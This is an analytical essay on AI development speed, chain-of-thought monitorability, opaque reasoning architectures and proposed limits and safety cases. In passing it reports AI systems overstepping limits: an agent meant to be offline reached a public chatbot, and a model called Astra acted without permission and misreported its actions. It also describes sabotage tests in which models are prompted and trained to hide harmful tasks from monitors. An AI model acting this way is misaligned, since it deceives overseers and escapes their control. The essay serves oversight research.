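If the pace of progress has doubled, a capability gain that used to save a developer a month now saves about two weeks, because the developer would have made the same progress in half the time. Each speed-up still matters more than the smaller saving suggests, because the time left before any given level of capability has also halved, so a lost week is a larger share of it.

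### Half as long with each generation

People who want faster AI progress often argue that alignment research depends on it. *Against racing to AGI* sets out this argument before opposing it. The argument is that stronger systems are more useful to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over, and that stronger systems can also do some of the research. Slowing AI would then slow alignment too, and little would be gained.

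One argument against a faster pace is that researchers need time with each system as well as access to it, and doubling the pace halves that time. Suppose a dangerous system arrives six months after one that can do useful safety research, and researchers need two of those months to learn what they can trust the earlier system with (both numbers are invented). That leaves four productive months. At twice the pace, the gap is three months and learning still takes two, so only one productive month remains. Researchers can keep using the earlier system after that, but the dangerous one will already exist.

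A developer could make up for the loss by running four times as many copies, if the work can be done in parallel. The agents in Anthropic's study worked in parallel and seemed to do better when they could read one another's results. Extra copies would not speed up an experiment that takes three months to run.

Model generations are already short. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. OpenAI first noticed Astra's underperformance on 20 August and published its findings on 4 November, still unsure of the cause. In those 11 weeks, Anthropic finished at least one model and perhaps two. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster cycle leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next.

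### Whether AI can speed up serial work

Shorter timelines would matter less if AI also let people think faster. Cotra (2026) estimates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute growth has not sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast for capability as a whole to double its pace. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a factor of two to three.
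2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a factor of two to three requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. It is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence.

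She compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for each day outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve. The effect matters for Soares's argument because it would speed up work that has to happen in sequence. His 25 years of serial alignment research would take two and a half years if AI accelerated every part of it tenfold.

So far, the evidence is that AI has made parallel alignment work much cheaper, but nobody has measured its effect on serial work. Anthropic's automated researchers mostly searched within existing methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals followed the same basic approach from the literature. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods for two of the faults, the result generalised much better for one and worse for the other. None of this resembles the rebuilding of basic concepts that Soares thinks alignment needs.

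### What developers gave up for time in 2026

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that on 12 September Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He hoped to gain an extra year or two. At the pace METR measured, a developer makes in one year the progress that used to take two. Returning to the earlier pace would therefore spread the next 12 months of progress over 24, gaining one year. Gaining two would mean slowing to a third of the present pace.

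OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Anthropic's third unreleased model finished training around the time of the call or soon after. But Anthropic may have started training it well before the call, and METR's visit ended less than seven weeks after the essay appeared, so this evidence is too early to show whether Anthropic is slowing down. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a strong reason not to slow down.

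OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August. Then, on 20 September, it halted a training run after an agent that was meant to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place. It also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes acted without permission and misreported what it had done. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

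These decisions refute the claim that competition makes any delay impossible, but they are much weaker evidence that developers would accept a year's delay. OpenAI stopped in response to particular failures and could resume once it had better safeguards. It did not stop to allow more time for research in general. A pause by one developer also benefits the world little if a rival soon reaches the same capability.

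Withholding information, as Anthropic did with its redactions, is another way to gain time. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it would help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Christiano's case for publication concerned what AI can do rather than how to build it, so he could accept some of this secrecy. But governments can respond only to what they know, and KSL reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

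### Findings that would change the price

Extra time later would be worth more if independent experts checked automated alignment research on problems without benchmarks and found few serious errors. It would also be worth more if a limit on pace bound all the leading developers, because they could spend the time on safety without falling behind.

A shortage of computing power could also lengthen the most useful period, if it slowed progress after AI had become good at safety research but before it became dangerous. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a doubling of speed through extra AI labour rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later.

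Other findings would lower the value. It would fall if a gap like Astra's persisted in later models, particularly on work that people can't easily check, or if generations got even shorter without a matching increase in the speed of long experiments. It would also fall if fixes found on small models kept working on much larger ones, because researchers would then gain less by waiting for realistic systems.

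The value of an extra month depends most on when the danger arrives. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thinks people have revised their forecasts too far in response to METR's assessment. But if Christiano is even roughly right, the valuable late period he described in 2023 has already begun. In that case, a developer that speeds up AI today can't count on gaining more valuable time later, and should treat most of the lost time as a full loss.

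## How to measure the trade and decide

A developer can measure much of what a technique does to its own models, though nobody can measure how far away dangerous systems are. The developer needs to separate a real safety gain from the improvement that any more capable model would show, and to measure how much more the model can now do without writing out its reasoning. It also needs a rule for acting on the results, preferably one that its rivals would follow too.

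### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far safety tests measure general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked on the study. Their rule of minimal capabilities externalities requires telling safety apart from general capability. The study's method has three steps.

1. The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
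2. A statistical method called principal component analysis found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's result on this combination is its capability score. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and its older and smaller Llama-2 7B scored −1.86. This single number accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' results.
3. For each safety benchmark, the team ranked the models by safety and by capability score, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

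The measure of agreement is the Spearman correlation. For n models without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%. The table shows three invented safety tests of five models, where rank 5 is the safest.

| Safety test (invented) | Safety ranks, from the least to the most capable model | Correlation with capability |
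|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 90% |
| B | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 30% |
| C | 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 | −90% |

A developer could probably improve its result on test A just by training a larger model, but improving its result on test B would require something else. More capable models do worse on test C, as they might on a test of how much a model could help someone who wanted to do harm.

Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences resemble test A. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, the correlation with capability was 79%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, it was 62%. Scores on both tests correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 68% on average, and Ren and colleagues count only correlations below 40% as low. A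 company could therefore present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

They found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would have a low correlation, and they want every new benchmark to report its correlation. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too. A high correlation can also mislead, because companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, and comparing finished models can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that training. The 26 models predate reasoning models, so the correlations may be different now.

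To judge one technique, a developer also needs to know how steeply the safety score rises with capability. Suppose it normally rises by four points for each unit of capability. A technique that adds two units of capability and 11 points of safety has contributed three points itself, because the other eight would have come with any equally capable model. If the safety score had risen by only six points, the model would be two points less safe than expected for its capability, despite the higher score. This calculation compares safety at a fixed level of capability, but converting benchmark points into a probability of catastrophe still takes guesswork.

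Tests of monitorability may be harder to use for safetywashing. If more intelligent models are harder to monitor, as OpenAI's November study concluded, more capable models would tend to score lower on a good test, so a developer couldn't improve its score by scaling up.

### Measuring silent reasoning

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should measure and disclose about new designs. Its first measure is opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without writing anything readable. Companies would publish the approximate range of depths across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The range would include research prototypes, partly because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before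 it has built its main product on it.

Outsiders would verify the reports, but they might not need to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks interviews with staff could be enough if employees could also report false statements to the verifier. A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth, calculated the same way, which would reveal little about how its own model works.

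The other measure compares how much a change in architecture or training raises overall capability with how much it raises capability without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability). The developer estimates both gains on a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and then compares them with the historical trend. Suppose that past models gained one point of no-CoT capability for every two points overall (invented figures). A new architecture that adds three points overall should then add 1.5 points of no-CoT capability. If it adds six no-CoT points instead, that is 4.5 more than general progress would explain.

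No-CoT capability is hard to measure accurately. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) writes that a test overestimates it if the model can reason in its answer. A test underestimates it if the model deliberately does badly, or if testers stop the model from producing meaningless filler tokens, which can give a network room for extra computation that it doesn't write out. Redwood recommends training the model on similar tasks before measuring it, so the result is closer to what the model could do.

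Redwood also wants companies to stress-test their monitoring. In one kind of test, a model has an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it. Testers first ask the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then train the model to hide what it is doing. In another kind, testers examine misbehaviour from real use and look for the largest planning steps the model never wrote down. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months and whenever a new method greatly increased depth. The second condition matters because a developer can now finish several models in six months.

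Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design was acceptable, and how it trades performance against monitorability. Redwood leaves the terms of that trade to the company, so even a bad policy would satisfy the proposal as long as it was public. Measuring depth can also miss some dangers. Agents that share parts of their internal state could communicate in ways nobody can read while adding very little depth, so Redwood asks companies to describe such communication separately.

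### Ratios and capability thresholds

A company could turn the comparison of the two capability gains into a decision rule, such as rejecting any architecture that raises capability without a chain of thought by more than twice what the trend predicts. But the ratio doesn't measure how capable a model has become. A much larger model with an ordinary architecture could gain 20 points overall and 10 without a chain of thought, exactly matching the invented trend, and still become able to plan sabotage without writing out its reasoning.

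A threshold limits the level itself. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes him as saying that people's ability to understand and monitor AI must reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, before developers cross a limit. OpenAI published the logarithm of its models' perplexity on held-out text from its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.70 would be equivalent to choosing between two.

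Pachocki expects major new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a good reason for a limit that doesn't depend on predicting which abilities will be dangerous.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses, however, and Pachocki lists several himself. Developers use different test data, and chain of thought raises capability without lowering perplexity. Some architectural changes also improve silent reasoning in ways that perplexity doesn't explain, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the effect of loops. OpenAI calculated its figures on private code, so outsiders can't verify them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes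 a METR staff member who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently.

On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's leaders took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce it.

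### Testing the result or banning the design

A limit can also apply directly to what a model can do undetected. The online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* opens by proposing one. ("Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in a network's internal representations instead of words.) Testers would do their best to get a model to commit difficult acts of sabotage in secret. The developer could use the model internally only if a monitor of the same capability still caught the sabotage. The monitor could use any tools for reading the network's internals that the developer uses in practice.

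People who disagree about whether loops are dangerous could all accept this rule, because the test would show who was right. A developer that failed the test could improve its monitor or undo the change that had made monitoring worse. The rule would also cover silent reasoning that came from ordinary scaling, which a ban on loops would not.

A reply in the same discussion argues for restricting the architecture as well. By the time anyone can run the sabotage tests, the company has spent a great deal on the model and wants to use it. Its staff would argue over whether the testers had tried hard enough. If the model failed, retraining with a different architecture would be so expensive that the company would probably patch the model instead. The tests also cover only a few known kinds of misbehaviour, whereas readable reasoning can reveal problems nobody was looking for.

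The evidence could also come too late. A new architecture may have little effect on silent reasoning at first but make it improve faster with each generation. Suppose an ordinary model line and a looped one both start with a no-CoT time horizon of four minutes (invented figures). If the ordinary line's horizon doubles every year and the looped line's doubles every six months, a test at the start finds no difference. Two years later, the horizons are 16 and 64 minutes, and the developer may have built everything around loops. The proposal's defender answers that getting a design removed from the next model once there is evidence of harm is easier than getting it banned on suspicion. That is probably true inside a company, but it assumes the evidence arrives before the company depends on the design.

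A categorical ban also makes violations easy to recognize. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about nuclear weapons. Once countries accept small nuclear weapons, there is no obvious size at which to stop. This is true even though a limit on explosive power might seem more logical, since the smallest nuclear weapons are less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Loops are similar, because a developer that runs its layers twice has no obvious reason not to run them three times. A limit on depth would need a number, and developers have not agreed on one.

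The ban may exclude the wrong systems. Running a network's layers twice adds no more depth than doubling their number, and nobody proposes to ban extra layers. The case for a ban is much stronger for designs that could reason for thousands of steps without writing, because they are far from current practice and a rule could define them precisely. For modest loops, it may work better to combine a general prohibition with numerical limits, as sports authorities do for doping. They use the limits to help detect doping, but an athlete who stays under them can still be guilty. Developers could similarly agree not to move reasoning out of the text, and treat a sharp rise in depth as evidence that someone had done so.

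### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

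The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some guidelines for developers. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. They should also keep automatic graders from seeing the chain of thought, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

For a model with readable reasoning, Schulz proposes a two-part argument. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without using its chain of thought, then that a monitor would catch the reasoning a catastrophe requires. The chain of thought can contain irrelevant or even false statements, as long as the model can't do the dangerous reasoning without exposing it. The developer has to separately rule out any way the model could cause a catastrophe without written reasoning.

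An architecture that raises no-CoT capability therefore directly weakens the first part. Astra's half-hour time horizon in mathematics doesn't mean that it could plan a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, but the claim that it couldn't needs more evidence than the same claim did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety cases are useful here because they require a developer that wants more efficient reasoning to say what will replace the lost argument.

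However, OpenAI's September guidelines begin late, at reinforcement learning, after the developer has chosen the architecture and paid for pretraining. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers, and says the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. These reviews could stop a model, but the developer would still be reluctant to waste an expensive training run. A short safety case before pretraining, based on smaller test models, would cost much less to act on.

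### Industry norms, reporting and accountability

The industry already had a norm that covered this choice. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* made four recommendations to developers of advanced AI:

- develop standard tests of monitorability and report the results;
- all else equal, avoid training the chain of thought to look nice;
- all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until people can learn as much by reading a network's internals;
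- use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

For example, the brief suggests that a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable. But all else is never equal when a design saves money, and the brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. OpenAI, a founding member of the forum, released Astra about seven months later. The norm didn't forbid the release, and it provided no way to judge how large a saving would justify a given loss of readability.

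Governments may want something firmer. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo think monitoring could become increasingly important for public safety and national security as AI takes on higher-stakes work. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market. According to The Next Web, the report must describe the company's evaluations and safeguards, and include external evaluators' findings and five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

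These samples let outsiders check a company's conclusions, but inputs and outputs alone may reveal little about reasoning that a model never wrote down. The deadline also falls long after the company has chosen an architecture. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company follows the European and Californian rules, applies to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from a model evading oversight. Redwood's reports would cover prototypes that such a framework could leave out.

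Readable reasoning can also serve as evidence after something goes wrong. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not gain capability in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. The paper calls the Hugging Face attack a conspiracy, a word that normally implies intent. Much of the evidence for that intent came from the agents' written reasoning.

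Oxford Law Blogs (2024) recommends treating a harmful AI system like a defectively designed product, so that the people who design, implement and use it bear the costs. Courts would then not have to establish what the machine intended, which weakens the argument from accountability. But an injured person may still need to show what was wrong with the design, and a readable record could help. For the same reason, a company facing liability might prefer models that leave less evidence, unless courts counted the missing record against it.

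### A worked decision

In this example, a developer can adopt a looped architecture for its next model. All the numbers are invented except the estimate for monitoring. An ordinary model uses 100 units of computing power per task, and an equally capable looped model uses 75 because it writes less. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20%, which brings the totals to 120 and 90. But if the looped model's sparser reasoning meant that monitoring each unit took twice as much computing power, the looped total would be 105, and the saving would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

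The developer trains two small models that differ only in their loops and compares them at equal capability. The looped one has gained four times as much no-CoT capability as the trend predicts. In sabotage tests, the monitor misses 25% of its attempts, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. The developer then has to turn these results into the inputs of the general test, in which a technique lowers the chance of catastrophe if s × l × q > d × w × (1 − r × v). It settles on the following estimates:

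- Equally capable systems are two percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe if they use loops (s = −2).
- Half of that harm remains when systems become dangerous, because better tools for reading networks remove the rest (l = 0.5).
- Adopting loops raises the chance that the dangerous systems use them by 40 percentage points (q = 0.4).
- Cheaper computing speeds up AI by three months (d = 0.25), and a year of preparation is worth one point (w = 1).
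- Half of the lost time comes back later and is worth twice as much (r = 0.5 and v = 2).

The left side is −2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.4 and the right side is zero, so the architecture fails. The chance of catastrophe rises by the right side minus the left, or 0.4 points. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Left side | Right side | Change in chance of catastrophe |
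|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 points |
| None of the lost time comes back (r = 0) | −0.4 | 0.25 | +0.65 points |
| Most rivals would adopt loops anyway (q = 0.05) | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 points |
| Later time is worth six times as much (v = 6) | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 points |
| New tools make looped models easier to oversee than ordinary ones (s = +0.5) | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 points |

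Only the last two changes reverse the answer. The argument from time would need r × v to exceed 2.6, but that product is probably below 1 if dangerous systems are already close. Evidence could more easily settle the sign of s. With the central guesses about time, the right side is zero, so the answer depends entirely on whether loops make an equally capable model easier or harder to oversee. More research on reading networks' internals could change that answer, but better forecasts of the speed-up could not.

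The developer could also spend its savings on safety research to offset the harm. But if the whole world's preparation is worth one point a year, 0.4 points equals nearly five months of it, which is a lot to expect from one company's savings. It might do better to use loops only where readable reasoning matters least, such as ordinary chat without tools, and keep the older design for agents that write code or do research. That would keep part of the savings, though staff would be tempted to extend the cheaper model to other work.

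The decision rules would lead to different decisions about this architecture. It would fail the ratio rule and a ban on loops. It would pass a perplexity limit if the model stayed below the limit on capability. It would pass a sabotage test only if the test's designers thought missing a quarter of attempts was acceptable, and a safety case would need a convincing replacement for the argument the developer had lost.

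### If competitors adopt it anyway

The third row of the table shows why a developer might go ahead. If nearly all its rivals would use loops anyway, its own choice adds only 0.05 points of risk, and it would lose the saving by refusing. But every rival can reason the same way. Suppose there are five developers, and each one's decision separately raises the chance that dangerous systems use loops by eight percentage points. Each developer then adds 0.08 points of risk, which may look small beside a large saving, but together they add the 0.4 points that made the design a bad choice.

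The estimate of q can also be self-fulfilling. When a leading company adopts loops, others learn that the design works and that the norm against it has little force, so each company should include its influence on rivals in q. Refusing may still help after a rival has adopted loops if other companies are undecided. It helps much less if it only moves customers to developers with weaker monitoring. In that case, the company might reduce risk more by adopting loops and publishing good ways to monitor them.

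Companies have sometimes held back voluntarily. Anthropic says it delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and that safety incidents were not the reason, and OpenAI has paused training several times. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, because it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

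A developer could instead promise not to use loops as long as the other leading developers don't. That would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of restraint, but it would work only if the developer could find out when a rival started using them. Verified reports of depth would therefore be useful even to companies that can't agree on a limit. If the reports showed that rivals still used ordinary designs, a developer could no longer excuse its own loops by saying everyone else was about to adopt them.
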